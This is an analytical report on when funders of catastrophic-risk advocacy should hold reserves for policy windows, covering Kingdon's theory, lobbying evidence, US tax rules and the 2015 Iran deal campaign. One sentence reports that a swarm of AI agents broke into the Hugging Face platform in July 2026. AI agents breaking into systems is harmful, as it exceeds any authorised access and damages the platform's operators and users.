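# Policy windows and changing room for funding in catastrophic risk advocacy

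## The question and the terms it needs

Catastrophic risk advocacy is the attempt to persuade governments to reduce the chance of disasters that could kill very large numbers of people, such as pandemics, nuclear war, and the misuse or loss of control of advanced artificial intelligence. Charities, think tanks and campaign groups do most of this work, and private donors pay for much of it. In an ordinary year, few of these groups' proposals become law. When a pandemic, a new technology or a lapsing treaty draws the attention of ministers and legislators, they can for a limited time adopt measures that were not politically possible before. This period is called a policy window, a term from the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of how issues reach the political agenda.

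This rhythm makes it hard for funders to decide when to spend. Suppose a foundation has $10 million for pandemic policy at a time when no legislature is interested in pandemics. It can spend all the money now on analysts and draft bills that may sit unread, but then it may have nothing left when a committee wants a bill. Or it can keep some back as a reserve, meaning money, people or proposals deliberately kept available for a future window. A reserve has a carrying cost, which includes the good the money could have done elsewhere in the meantime. If the foundation saves everything, there may also be nobody trained to write a bill when the window opens.

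The first question is whether funders and advocacy groups should hold reserves for a policy window at all. The second is how the amount of money and staff that a field can use well changes when a window opens. Three recent episodes are relevant to both: the aftermath of COVID-19, from 2020; the AI policy moment of 2023; and the expiry in February 2026 of New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

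### Capacity, marginal value and room

Policy capacity is the people, relationships, reputation and drafted proposals that a field can use to influence government. A think tank with a former Senate aide on staff and a finished bill on screening orders for synthetic DNA has policy capacity, even in a year when no committee will consider the bill.

Some funders pay for such capacity well ahead of any demand. Alexander Berger, chief executive of the funder Coefficient Giving, defended the practice in an interview, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). He saw a large space for philanthropy to build technical expertise "before the government is ready to regulate", partly because regulators could later hire the same people. Smith's example is Redwood Research, an AI safety group that Coefficient helped to start and gave $36 million in November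 2025. When a swarm of AI agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two main outside groups to analyse the breach. The expertise was in place before anyone knew when it would be needed, although the example flatters the funder and concerns technical analysis for a company rather than the passage of a law.

Marginal value is the good done by the next dollar or the next person, rather than the average across all of them. If three lawyers can draft a bill in the time available, a fourth adds little, even if the bill is very valuable. Averages mislead here because a record of good work doesn't show what limits further work. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mainly on global health, gives the example of Smile Train, a surgery charity that it judged to have enough money for its core programme but too few skilled surgeons.

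Room for more funding is how much more money a group or field can spend before the next dollar does less good than a funder requires. For example, a nuclear policy group has $300,000 of room if that sum would pay for two more analysts whose work would meet the funder's standard, but a third analyst's work would not. The amount of room therefore depends on both the group and the funder's standard.

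GiveWell (2021) shows this with an invented example. GiveWell scores every opportunity as a multiple of the good done by GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. In the example, its researchers find two malaria programmes needing $5 million each, both at eight times cash, and a $20 million programme of cash transfers at one times cash. If the minimum standard is eight, room for funding is $10 million. If the standard is one, it is $30 million. A donor who funded all three programmes would get an average of about 3.3 times cash per dollar, but the last $20 million would do only as much good as cash.

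Advocacy has no such unit. The worth of a briefing paper on reactor safeguards or model testing depends heavily on whether anyone in government will want it, so the funder's standard rests on a judgement about politics. Funders still apply the same reasoning. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger describes a long-standing effort to equalise marginal returns by moving money between funds until another dollar would do as much good in one as in another. He also points to a weakness in this approach, which is that many of Coefficient's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or in effect incubated an organisation. Those grants far exceeded the minimum standard, but a funder that only compared existing requests would have missed them and underestimated the field's room for funding.

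### How much is worth spending, and how fast

Absorptive capacity is the amount of new money or staff a group or field can use well in a given time. For example, a five-person biosecurity group with one experienced manager might train two recruits well in a year, and it could not quickly add a second experienced manager even with a larger grant.

Room for more funding is the total amount an organization can use, and absorptive capacity is the rate at which it can use it. An organization may have room for a large sum but be able to spend it only slowly. In late 2009, GiveWell found that VillageReach, a health charity, had room for several million dollars over six years. A donor who looked only at the total might have given it all at once, leaving most of it idle in a bank account.

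GiveWell later ran into the same difficulty. In 2021 it projected $560 million in available funds but only $450 million in needs that its researchers could identify at an acceptable standard. It attributed the shortfall mainly to the limited capacity of its research staff, then 22 people, and thought there were good opportunities they had not yet found. It therefore planned to carry money over into 2022 and lower its standard only slightly. For 2023 it forecast the reverse, with $1 billion of identified needs and $950 million of funds. GiveWell does not count an opportunity as room for funding until someone has found it. But if its diagnosis was right, there were enough opportunities in 2021 to use the money at its standard, and GiveWell lacked the staff to find them in time.

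GiveDirectly, by contrast, could use very large sums well, but GiveWell counted none of that capacity as room for funding because it had set its minimum standard well above cash transfers.

The mismatch is clearest in disasters, because donations tend to arrive with the news. After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, GiveWell concluded that the relief effort in general had no room for more funding, because the Japanese government could pay for the best response possible. The 2010 earthquake in Haiti was harder to judge. The needs were dire, but many of the worst obstacles were logistical and did not depend on money, and GiveWell thought there might already be too many charities on the ground. Relief work is only loosely analogous to lobbying, but it suggests that money may not be the scarce input when public attention is greatest.

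The funder's own staff can be the limit too. Berger writes that expanding existing grantees and creating new "highly absorptive organizations" compete for scarce grantmaker time. New organisations take far more work per dollar at first but can achieve more later, and he was prepared for Coefficient's AI giving not to rise dramatically in 2026 if that allowed more growth in the longer term. More money in the first year could not have produced the later growth of one Coefficient grantee, MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Coefficient made a first grant of $250,000 in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS. The first MATS cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. By early 2026 the programme had a few dozen staff and ran several cohorts a year of around 100 scholars each.

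### The three fields and their funders

The advocates this report covers work in three fields. AI safety is the work of keeping advanced AI systems under human control and away from people who would use them to do great harm. Biosecurity covers preventing and preparing for pandemics, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. Nuclear security, in the broad sense that funders use, includes arms control as well as protecting weapons and materials.

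Coefficient Giving is a leading private funder of the first two. It was called Open Philanthropy until it announced its new name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The organisation goes back to 2011 and to the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to Smith, their fortune supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. It has been turning its programmes into funds that other philanthropists can join. Smith also calls it a favourite of executives at the AI company Anthropic, and its critics in the AI industry are likely to raise that connection whenever its grantees argue for AI regulation.

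Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs pooled funds, including one for nuclear weapons policy. The older nuclear field developed with support from other funders. The MacArthur Foundation and Carnegie Corporation of New York, both endowed foundations, were for decades among its largest private supporters. Ploughshares, a smaller grantmaker focused on nuclear weapons, raises its money from donors.

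### What the law lets the money do

In the United States, an organisation's legal form determines whether it can spend money on research, lobbying or election campaigns. The table summarises the rules described in Chung's *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (2025) and the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024). The labels 501(c)(3) and 501(c)(4) refer to paragraphs of the tax code, and a PAC is a political action committee.

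| Legal form | Lobbying on legislation | Spending on elections |
|---|---|---|
| Private foundation: a 501(c)(3) with few sources of money | Generally taxed at 20% of the amount spent | No support for or opposition to candidates |
| Public charity: a 501(c)(3) with many sources of money | Allowed if not a "substantial part" of its activities | No support for or opposition to candidates |
| Social welfare group: a 501(c)(4) | Unlimited | Allowed if not its primary activity |
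| PAC | Not its function | May give a candidate up to $5,000 per election; an individual may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year |
| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited gifts in and unlimited spending, but no contributions to candidates and no coordination with them or with parties |

These rules define lobbying narrowly. Chung notes that the definition generally excludes nonpartisan research, testimony a legislature has officially requested, and contact with government agencies about matters other than legislation. A charity can therefore build much of its policy capacity without using up its lobbying allowance.

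The size of that allowance depends on which of two tests applies. Under the default test, courts look at all the circumstances, and Chung cites cases in which they accepted lobbying at between 5% and 20% of spending. A public charity other than a church may instead choose a numerical test. *Measuring lobbying activity*, an IRS guidance page, sets the limit at 20% of the first $500,000 of a charity's spending, with smaller percentages after that and a ceiling of $1 million. A group that spends $2 million a year may therefore spend $250,000 (12.5%) on lobbying, while one that spends $50 million may spend $1 million (2%). Once a charity's budget passes $17 million, further donations don't increase the amount it can spend on lobbying untaxed, whatever is happening in Congress.

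The numerical test does allow some extra lobbying in a busy year. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, but it loses its exemption only if its lobbying "normally" exceeds 150% of the limit, which the tax agency generally judges over four years. If the $2 million group spent $100,000 on direct lobbying in each of three quiet years, it could spend $600,000 in the fourth, when a window was open. It would owe $87,500 in tax, and its four-year total of $900,000 would be well below the $1.5 million above which it could lose its exemption. Appeals to the public have a separate limit, a quarter as large. Few charities can use this flexibility, because under 2% of those eligible had chosen the numerical test, according to a 2012 article that Chung cites.

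Private foundations such as MacArthur and Carnegie cannot choose it. They can still support charities that lobby, because the IRS's *General support grants to public charities* generally exempts a grant from the tax if the foundation has not earmarked it for lobbying. A foundation that wants to help while legislators are considering a bill does best to give unrestricted money and let the charity decide how to use it.

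A 501(c)(4) group is not subject to the limit on lobbying by charities. The IRS allows it to lobby as its sole activity, provided the legislation is relevant to its programmes, but donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions. In a 1983 case, the Supreme Court noted that an organisation can run a charity for work funded by deductible gifts and a separate 501(c)(4) for lobbying.

Groups that also want to influence elections add a super PAC, a committee that may take unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations and unions to finance independent spending (Federal Election Commission, *Political Action Committees (PACs)*). *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that Guardrails Alliance, an AI safety group backed by technology workers, has both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4). Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that favours AI safeguards, has ties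 to three super PACs. Their chief opponent is Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by OpenAI's president and investors in the company, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

Money is hard to move between these forms once it has been given. Anthropic (2026) has given Public First Action $40 million in two donations, on terms that bar using it to influence a candidate's election, while the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the allied super PAC network. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* adds that people usually read the "primary activity" rule as keeping a 501(c)(4)'s election work below half of its spending. In Transformer's view, the restriction on Anthropic's gifts called into question how much influence the advocates of safeguards had in the 2026 midterms. It matters who holds a reserve,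 because an individual donor can still put the money into research, lobbying or an election campaign when a window opens, while a charity can never spend it on an election campaign.

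## How a policy window opens and closes

John Kingdon set out the theory of policy windows in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, after interviewing people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He wanted to know why officials take up some problems and leave others alone. His answer, now called the multiple streams framework, divides policymaking into three streams that run at the same time and largely independently of one another.

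The problem stream contains the conditions that compete for officials' attention, such as a rising death rate or a run of accidents. The policy stream contains the ideas that specialists inside and outside government work on. The politics stream covers elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and pressure from organised groups. Because the streams are separate, a solution can exist for years before anyone attaches it to a problem.

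Suppose a biosecurity group has written a bill that would make companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. In Kingdon's account, a window for the bill can open either when a new problem, such as a laboratory accident, gets officials' attention or when the politics shift, for instance because a sympathetic legislator takes over the relevant committee. Improving the bill does not open a window. Once one is open, somebody has to persuade officials that the bill addresses the problem and suits the current politics. Kingdon called such a person a policy entrepreneur, and used "coupling" for joining the three streams of problems, policies and politics. If nobody joins them before attention moves on or the committee changes hands again, the window closes and the group has to wait for another.

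DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 journal articles that applied the framework between 2014 and 2022. They also report a long-standing complaint that researchers use its vocabulary without agreeing on what the words mean. Even definitions of coupling differ. DeLeo and colleagues say that all three streams must join, while Global Family Research Project's *Evaluation Based on Theories of the Policy Process* says at least two must. Perry and Uuk (2019), in *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process*, an early application to AI, write as if the entrepreneur's coupling opens the window, whereas in Kingdon's version the window opens first. Because its terms are defined so loosely, the framework is better at describing how a law came about than at forecasting the next one.

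Kingdon was also explaining how issues reach the agenda, which is easier than getting a policy adopted. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats the two as separate puzzles because governments consider many proposals that they never adopt. An advocate can use a policy window to get a hearing, a ministerial speech and a draft bill without getting a law passed.

### Scheduled and unscheduled windows

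Some windows open on a known date. Governments pass annual budgets and hold elections, and many American programmes need reauthorisation, a vote to renew a law that is about to lapse. Treaties also expire, and nuclear advocates knew five years ahead when New START would end. Other windows open without notice, after a plane crash, a scandal or an unexpected election result. Kingdon thought that both kinds mattered but that the scheduled kind dominated in Washington.

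Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, tested this in Canada. He sorted Kingdon's windows into four types and counted how often members of the federal parliament mentioned six issues between 1977 and 1992: acid rain, nuclear power, Indigenous affairs, the constitution, drugs and capital punishment. He compared those counts with press coverage, crime and unemployment rates, and the dates of budgets, elections and other fixed political events.

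| Type of window | What opens it | What Howlett found |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | A scheduled event, such as a budget or an election | Evidence in all six issues |
| Spillover | A related issue that is already under debate | Strong link between Indigenous affairs and the constitution, weak link between acid rain and nuclear power |
| Discretionary | A politician's decision to take up a matter of public concern | Some evidence for capital punishment and drugs |
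| Random | A crisis or accident | No evidence |

Mentions of all six issues rose around the speech from the throne, in which a Canadian government announces its programme. They also clustered before and after elections. Howlett concluded that the more institutionalised a window is, the more often it occurs, and that advocates should plan around the calendar.

The finding that random windows are absent deserves less weight. Howlett tested for them by checking whether mentions of an issue followed a regular cycle or fluctuated like random noise, and all six series had cycles. But a parliament's timetable will produce cycles anyway, and one large shock would not turn a cyclical series into noise. His nuclear series had cycles even though it covers 1986, the year of the Chernobyl disaster. Many of the correlations with scheduled events are also weak (between 0.12 and 0.22 for throne speeches),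 and he measured talk in parliament, not laws. His results are good evidence that scheduled windows are common, but we can learn little from them about how much policy follows a disaster.

Scheduled windows can stay shut for a long time, which matters a great deal to funders. In a large study of American lobbying, Baumgartner, Berry and three co-authors found that Congress could reconsider the country's membership of the World Trade Organization only once every five years, and that lobbying on the 2002 farm bill largely stopped after it passed. A group that arrives a few months late for a vote of this kind may wait years for the next. But the study also found that such renewals make up only a small part of what lobbyists work on, so an advocate cannot count on having one.

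### Focusing events and fading attention

The best-known unscheduled windows follow a focusing event. Kingdon used the term loosely for disasters, symbols that catch on, and policymakers' personal experiences. The political scientist Thomas Birkland narrowed it. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), he defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because nobody can tell how much an event will focus attention until its effects have appeared.

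Birkland's own cases persuaded him to abandon his assumption that people see what failed in a disaster and fix it. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less and talked about spills in general. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, by contrast, the nuclear industry was keen to testify, because the accident had done no visible damage and the industry could present it as proof that its layers of safety equipment worked.

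Another limit is that people can disagree about what caused an event. Birkland and Regina Lawrence found that after the 1999 Columbine shooting, the press and Congress proposed many causes, including guns, video games, poor parenting and underfunded schools. Congress enacted a much narrower set of measures that were within its power, namely harsher penalties and money for school security and violence prevention. A pandemic or an AI accident would leave similar room for rival explanations. This is one reason people dispute whether a warning shot, a harmful but survivable event that reveals a larger danger, would make governments act.

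Attention then fades, in a pattern Anthony Downs described in "Up and Down with Ecology", a 1972 article on environmental politics. In his issue-attention cycle, a problem first exists without much public notice. An event then sets off alarm and a burst of enthusiasm for solving it. In the third stage, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Interest then declines, and the issue enters a long final stage of only occasional attention, although any agencies or programmes created earlier may survive. Birkland concludes from this that supporters of a new law want to move during the alarm, while opponents want to delay until the costs are clear.

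Government activity seems to follow public concern fairly closely. Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's idea on American federal organisations in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They found that activity peaked either in the period of greatest public concern or in the one immediately after.

There is no good measurement of how long a policy window lasts. Kingdon wrote only that windows "do not stay open long". Birkland looked for the effects of an event over the following two years, but he chose that period himself, and he notes that some effects fade much sooner and others last far longer. Howlett found cycles of four months to two and a half years, but these measure how often an issue returned to parliamentary debate, not how long a law had a chance of passing. A proper estimate would need a way to date the opening and closing of windows that doesn't depend on whether anything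 passed, and it would have to include windows in which nothing did. Without such an estimate, a funder who plans on six weeks or two years is guessing. The firmest limits come from institutions. For example, a bill in the US Congress dies when that Congress ends, so it has at most two years to pass.

### How often lobbying changes policy

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) is the best source on how often advocacy succeeds, which case studies of famous laws can't show. The researchers set out to sample lobbying as it normally happens. They drew organisations from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, giving more weight to the more active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. This produced 98 issues, from trade with China to the fees social workers could charge for seeing nursing home patients. The researchers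 interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for about four years.

Most of the time nothing happened.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 68 issues | 58 issues |
| Modest change | 13 issues | 13 issues |
| Significant change | 17 issues | 27 issues |

When policy changed, the change was usually large, which fits a pattern of long quiet periods and occasional bursts. On most issues (62 of the 98), lobbying had begun before the researchers' first two-year period and continued after it.

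Money predicted the outcome poorly. The side that spent more on lobbying got its way 52% of the time, and the side with larger campaign contributions did so 47% of the time. According to the publisher's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts. Baumgartner and colleagues do not conclude that money is useless, because rich groups often had poor allies who shared their wins and losses, and well-funded campaigns tended to bring out well-funded opponents. Only 19 issues had a large imbalance between the sides. Advocates of change had the advantage on 12 of these and got some change on five. Defenders of existing policy had it on seven and lost only once.

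A statistical model in the same study gives a better idea of what extra money might buy. It puts the chance of at least modest change within two years at 17% when the resources of the side seeking change, relative to its opponents', are at the 20th percentile, and at 32% when they are at the 80th. The researchers found no significant effect after four years. A rise of 15 percentage points could be well worth having for an advocacy funder, although moving that far up the scale might take a great deal of money.

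The White House mattered more. The administration pushed for change on twelve issues, and policy changed significantly on seven of them within two years, compared with ten of the other 86. Presidents may prefer fights they expect to win, so these figures probably overstate their influence. Even so, the pattern supports Kingdon's view that politics can open a window without a disaster.

The evidence for his framework is weaker on attention. Across the 98 issues, attention from the press and government barely correlated with policy change (0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four). Policy changed significantly on four of the seven most prominent issues, but three of those were major presidential initiatives, which journalists may have covered because change was likely. The study compared attention between issues and did not look at sudden rises within one, so it did not directly test what happens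 after a focusing event. It does suggest that publicity alone is a poor sign of an open window.

Other work finds that organised interests have more influence. Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) contrasts the lobbying study with research by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who recorded the positions of 30 leading interest groups and ten heavily lobbying industries on more than 2,000 policy questions from opinion polls. These positions predicted outcomes substantially better than public opinion did. Both results can be true, because Gilens and Page looked at an elite set of groups and at questions prominent enough for a pollster to ask, and they compared groups with the public rather than with their opponents. Baumgartner and colleagues also point out that existing policy may favour groups that won earlier fights, and those groups then need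 only block change.

### Whether prepared proposals win

Many people in catastrophic risk advocacy believe that when a crisis comes, legislators use whatever has already been drafted. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by the blogger gabsherm, argues this for AI policy, using three American laws as evidence. Each law only partly supports the claim.

The first is the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), the bank rescue of 2008. Treasury officials wrote a contingency memo in April 2008, known as "Break the Glass", which set out ways to rescue the banks. They drafted the three-page bill in September, when the crisis was already under way. gabsherm conflates the two documents in saying that TARP's terms came largely from a three-page proposal drafted months before the crash. The House of Representatives voted down an expanded version of the bill on 29 September, and the law that passed on 3 October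 was far longer, with oversight bodies, limits on executives' pay and release of the money in stages. The Treasury had presented the bill as a plan to buy banks' bad mortgage assets, but it spent the first of the money mainly on bank shares. Preparation gave the government ideas and a first proposal, but Congress rewrote many of the conditions.

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed in 2022, requires operators of essential services to report serious cyberattacks to the government. gabsherm traces it to the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, a breach of software that many federal agencies used. The text was ready before the hack became public, but Congress took more than a year afterward to pass the law. In the meantime, a ransomware attack shut down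 the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel supply line, so it is hard to say which event opened the window. Congress had also passed more than twenty of the commission's recommendations through a scheduled window, its annual defence bill, days before news of the SolarWinds hack broke.

The PATRIOT Act is the clearest of the three. It became law less than seven weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and widened the government's surveillance powers. Birkland agrees with gabsherm about its origins, writing that many and perhaps most of its provisions were already on the political right's wish list. The official commission on the attacks was created more than a year later and did not report until 2004, so Congress legislated before anyone had worked out in detail what had gone wrong. Birkland points to lax airport screening and cockpit doors that did not lock, weaknesses that aviation specialists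 had known about for years. Congress addressed those too, along with many older aviation security ideas that had little to do with how the hijackers got on board. Proposals benefited more from being ready than from being relevant to the attacks, which is a reason to doubt that a crisis will select the best policy.

All three laws drew on people inside government. The Treasury wrote its own plan, Congress had set up the Solarium Commission and sitting legislators led it, and gabsherm acknowledges that internal relationships produced the legislation in every case. Similarly, about 40% of the advocates identified in the lobbying study were government officials. These examples are therefore weak evidence that an outside charity with a finished bill would have been as successful. They fit better with advice to build relationships with officials well before a crisis.

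Selection is also a problem, because gabsherm chose three laws that passed. To test whether preparation helps, one would have to compare prepared proposals, including those that failed in an open window, with proposals written in a hurry. Nobody seems to have done this. The lobbying study offers a rough check. Advocates had been working on 67 of its 98 issues since before the study began, long enough in most cases to have a proposal ready, yet policy changed on only 40 of the 98 within four years. American farm groups, for example, had a bill to open food trade with Cuba and reintroduced it in every Congress from 2001. It never came close to passing, because neither party's presidential candidates wanted to lose Cuban-American votes in Florida. Having a proposal ready is probably close to necessary when a window lasts only weeks, but it is clearly not enough.

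### Windows seen in hindsight, and windows that advocates open

A more basic objection is that people usually identify windows after the fact, and the strongest evidence that a window was open is that a policy passed. Every success then counts as support for the theory, and no failure counts against it, because the window may have been closed or the entrepreneur clumsy. Birkland concedes that his own theory also reasons backwards from outcomes.

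In hindsight, people can also credit an event with changes that were already happening. Birkland cites earlier research by Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who found that the closed circle of officials and legislators promoting nuclear power in the United States had collapsed by 1974. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the industry's growth. An anti-nuclear group that studied only the aftermath of the accident would have misjudged when its work had mattered.

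The objection limits what a funder can do with the idea of a window, but doesn't make the idea useless. It mostly doesn't apply to scheduled windows, because anyone can list the budgets, renewals and expiries of the next five years and later count how many led to a change. For unscheduled windows, a funder has to act on signs visible at the time, such as a committee asking for draft text or a minister promising a bill, and some of those signs will be false.

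Advocates can sometimes help open a policy window themselves. Civil rights marches in the 1960s helped put legislation that Congress had long avoided on the agenda, and climate campaigners have made climate change an issue that some people vote on. But outside pressure is hard to direct. A government that feels it must act may choose whatever looks decisive at the time, so pressure is safer when a workable proposal already exists.

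Officials can open a window themselves, without a disaster or a deadline. In 1997, for example, John Leshy, the top lawyer at the US Interior Department, reopened a dormant fight over mining waste by issuing a new legal reading of an 1872 law. His opinion allowed only one processing site for each mining claim, which would have constrained large mines. Baumgartner and colleagues record that the mining industry went to Congress to overturn it and by the end of 1999 had won an exemption for a single proposed mine. After George W. Bush became president in 2001, his appointees at the department withdrew the policy.

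## How an open window changes what a field can usefully spend

When a policy window opens, each dollar of advocacy can achieve more, so a field's room for more funding grows. How much it grows depends on the field's existing capacity, and how much of the new room the field can use depends on how fast it can expand. A simple model illustrates this, using only invented numbers.

Suppose that the marginal value of a dollar is

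A√(K/x)

Here x is the field's annual spending, A is political opportunity, and K is policy capacity built earlier, expressed in dollars. The value of another dollar falls as spending rises, and equals A when x equals K. Spending has to quadruple to halve the value of another dollar. A field with more contacts and drafted bills has a larger K, so it can spend more before that value falls to A.

A funder with a minimum standard b should keep giving until the marginal value drops to b. Setting A√(K/x) equal to b and solving for x gives the room for funding:

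x = K(A/b)²

A field with a capacity K of $4 million has $4 million of room for funding in a quiet year, when A equals b. If a window opens and A doubles, its room rises fourfold to $16 million. If the field had halved its capacity to $2 million beforehand, its room would rise to only $8 million.

Now add a speed limit, and suppose that the field can at most double its spending before the window closes.

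| | Capacity kept | Capacity halved beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Spending in the quiet year | $4 million | $2 million |
| Room when the window opens | $16 million | $8 million |
| Usable before it closes | $8 million | $4 million |

A donor who arrived with $12 million to fill the first field's new room could place only $4 million of it.

The model also gives a rough estimate of how much good is lost to each problem. Adding up the value of every dollar gives a total of 2A√(Kx). Let one unit of good be what a dollar does at the funder's minimum standard. When opportunity doubles, the $4 million that the field was already spending does 16 million units of good instead of 8 million. Doubling the budget adds another 6.6 million. The $8 million that the field can't spend in time would have added 9.4 million, but the donor can get 8 million by spending it elsewhere at the minimum standard, so the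 speed limit loses about 1.4 million units. By the same method, halving the capacity beforehand loses about 7.3 million, roughly five times as much. That figure leaves out the cost of maintaining the larger capacity through the quiet years, which could cancel the advantage if windows are rare.

These results depend on the square root, which I chose for convenience and not from data.

If marginal value instead halved every time spending doubled, doubling the opportunity would only double the room for funding, to $8 million, and the speed limit would make no difference. The model also leaves out opponents. A vote that makes one side's money more valuable usually does the same for the other side's, and the two sides' spending can partly cancel out, as it does in elections.

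### What limits the speed

Grant vetting, hiring, credibility with officials, legal form and management limit how quickly a field can usefully spend more. Money can ease some of these constraints within weeks.

Vetting takes time because a funder has to find out whether a group can do what it proposes. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* describes a recent grant round in which the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million, out of more than $68 million in promising proposals. A funder with a vote ten weeks away would struggle to run an open call on that scale. It can make smaller grants to limit the cost of a mistake. During Donald Trump's first term, Ploughshares Fund invited proposals for projects under $10,000 and made ten grants from nearly 30 applications. Only two of the ten went to new grantees. Giving to familiar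 groups saves time, but the funder must already know the field. It can hire extra people to read applications, but it can't quickly hire people who know the field, and AI funders are short of them too.

Funders can buy some kinds of labour easily. Ploughshares Fund's *Grants* lists $10,200 for a short-term organiser at the campaign group Beyond the Bomb, and $25,000 for one person's outreach to Congress on Iran, North Korea and arms control with Russia. Pollsters and consultants can also start at short notice. Specialists who can explain uranium enrichment to a senator are scarcer. Funders can use grants to free more of these specialists' time, but they can't train new ones before a vote.

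Advertising is probably the quickest thing to buy, so it gives neither side a lasting advantage. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt similarly argue in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that flooding Congress with phone calls once showed that a cause had mass support, but became nearly useless when everyone did it.

Credibility with officials is the slowest to build. It comes from years of giving accurate answers, and a group that first contacts a senator's office during a crisis has no such record. An organiser can sometimes borrow credibility by persuading a retired general to sign a letter, but only if somebody already knows the general. A field can also have plenty of expertise but lack people who can use it in politics. When the Hewlett Foundation had its Nuclear Security Initiative evaluated, the evaluators heard that funders had favoured research too heavily, and they concluded that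 policy change needs analysis, advocacy and coordination.

An established organisation can set up a new legal entity quickly. In July 2015 the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a powerful pro-Israel lobbying group, backed a new 501(c)(4) called Citizens for Nuclear Free Iran. The Hill's *New group backed by AIPAC targets deal* reported that the group could raise and spend unlimited amounts with little disclosure. AIPAC already had the donors, whereas a small charity would have to find them. Ploughshares can pay for lobbying more freely than a private foundation because it raises money from the public. Inside Philanthropy's *Ploughshares Fund* says the fund will support "direct lobbying programs".

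Management is also hard to expand at short notice. Someone has to decide who does what when new staff and grants arrive, and an experienced manager who joins mid-campaign has to learn the organisation and the issue. Organisations can move existing staff onto the urgent work, but their other work then suffers.

### The 2015 campaign for the Iran nuclear deal

Ploughshares faced most of these limits in the summer of 2015, and its staff published figures on how they dealt with them. On 14 July, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under a law passed in May, Congress had 60 days to review the agreement (Davenport 2015, *Congress Fails to Block Iran Deal*). The deal would go ahead unless both chambers passed a resolution of disapproval with the two-thirds majorities needed to override President Obama's veto.

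The window therefore had a known closing date, 17 September, and supporters of the deal only had to hold a minority in one chamber. Most campaigns for new safety laws are harder because they need Congress to act.

According to a Ploughshares programme officer in the Huffington Post, Ploughshares normally awarded about $4 million in grants a year, but had to award an unplanned $2 million in three months as donors increased their contributions. If ordinary grants continued at $1 million a quarter, this tripled its usual pace. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Joe Cirincione on October 15, 2014* (2014) gives a higher baseline of about $5.5 million a year, which would make the pace about two and a half times the usual one.

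Either figure exceeds the doubling assumed in the model, but it describes one funder over one quarter. Over a full year, an extra $2 million on top of $4 million is only a 50% increase. The extra $2 million was also small relative to the field. Open Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, written around the same time, estimated that large American foundations spent about $30 million a year on nuclear weapons issues. The case is therefore good evidence that one funder can increase its spending sharply, but weak evidence that a whole field can.

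Ploughshares staff sped up grantmaking by choosing projects several weeks ahead where they could, and they sometimes moved money within days. The board let them make more grants and do so faster. Policy and communications staff, who did not usually work on grants, looked for projects. Over half the grants went to current or former grantees, and the most effective newcomers were groups that Ploughshares had approached months earlier.

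It could do this because it had already built a network of more than 85 organisations and 200 individuals who favoured a negotiated settlement. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Philanthropy as the Backbone for Collective Impact*, by Tabitha Jordan and Benjamin Loehrke of Ploughshares, reports that the work began in 2010, when the prospects for a deal looked bleak, and cost nearly $12 million over five years. Other funders had paid for part of the same capacity. The Skoll Global Threats Fund, for example, was spending $1 million to $2 million a year on nuclear security, mainly on Iran, according to Open Philanthropy (2014). The $2 million surge therefore followed several times as much spending.

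The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that opposed the campaign, went through Ploughshares' annual reports and listed many of the grants. Capital Research Center's *The White House’s Iran Treaty Echo Chamber* gives these totals for four of the recipients:

| Grantee | Type of group | 2013–14 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| J Street and its education fund | Pro-Israel group that supported the deal | About $100,000 | $575,000 |
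| National Iranian American Council | Advocacy group | About $160,000 | $245,000 |
| Atlantic Council | Think tank | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Center for a New American Security | Think tank | About $165,000 | $125,000 |

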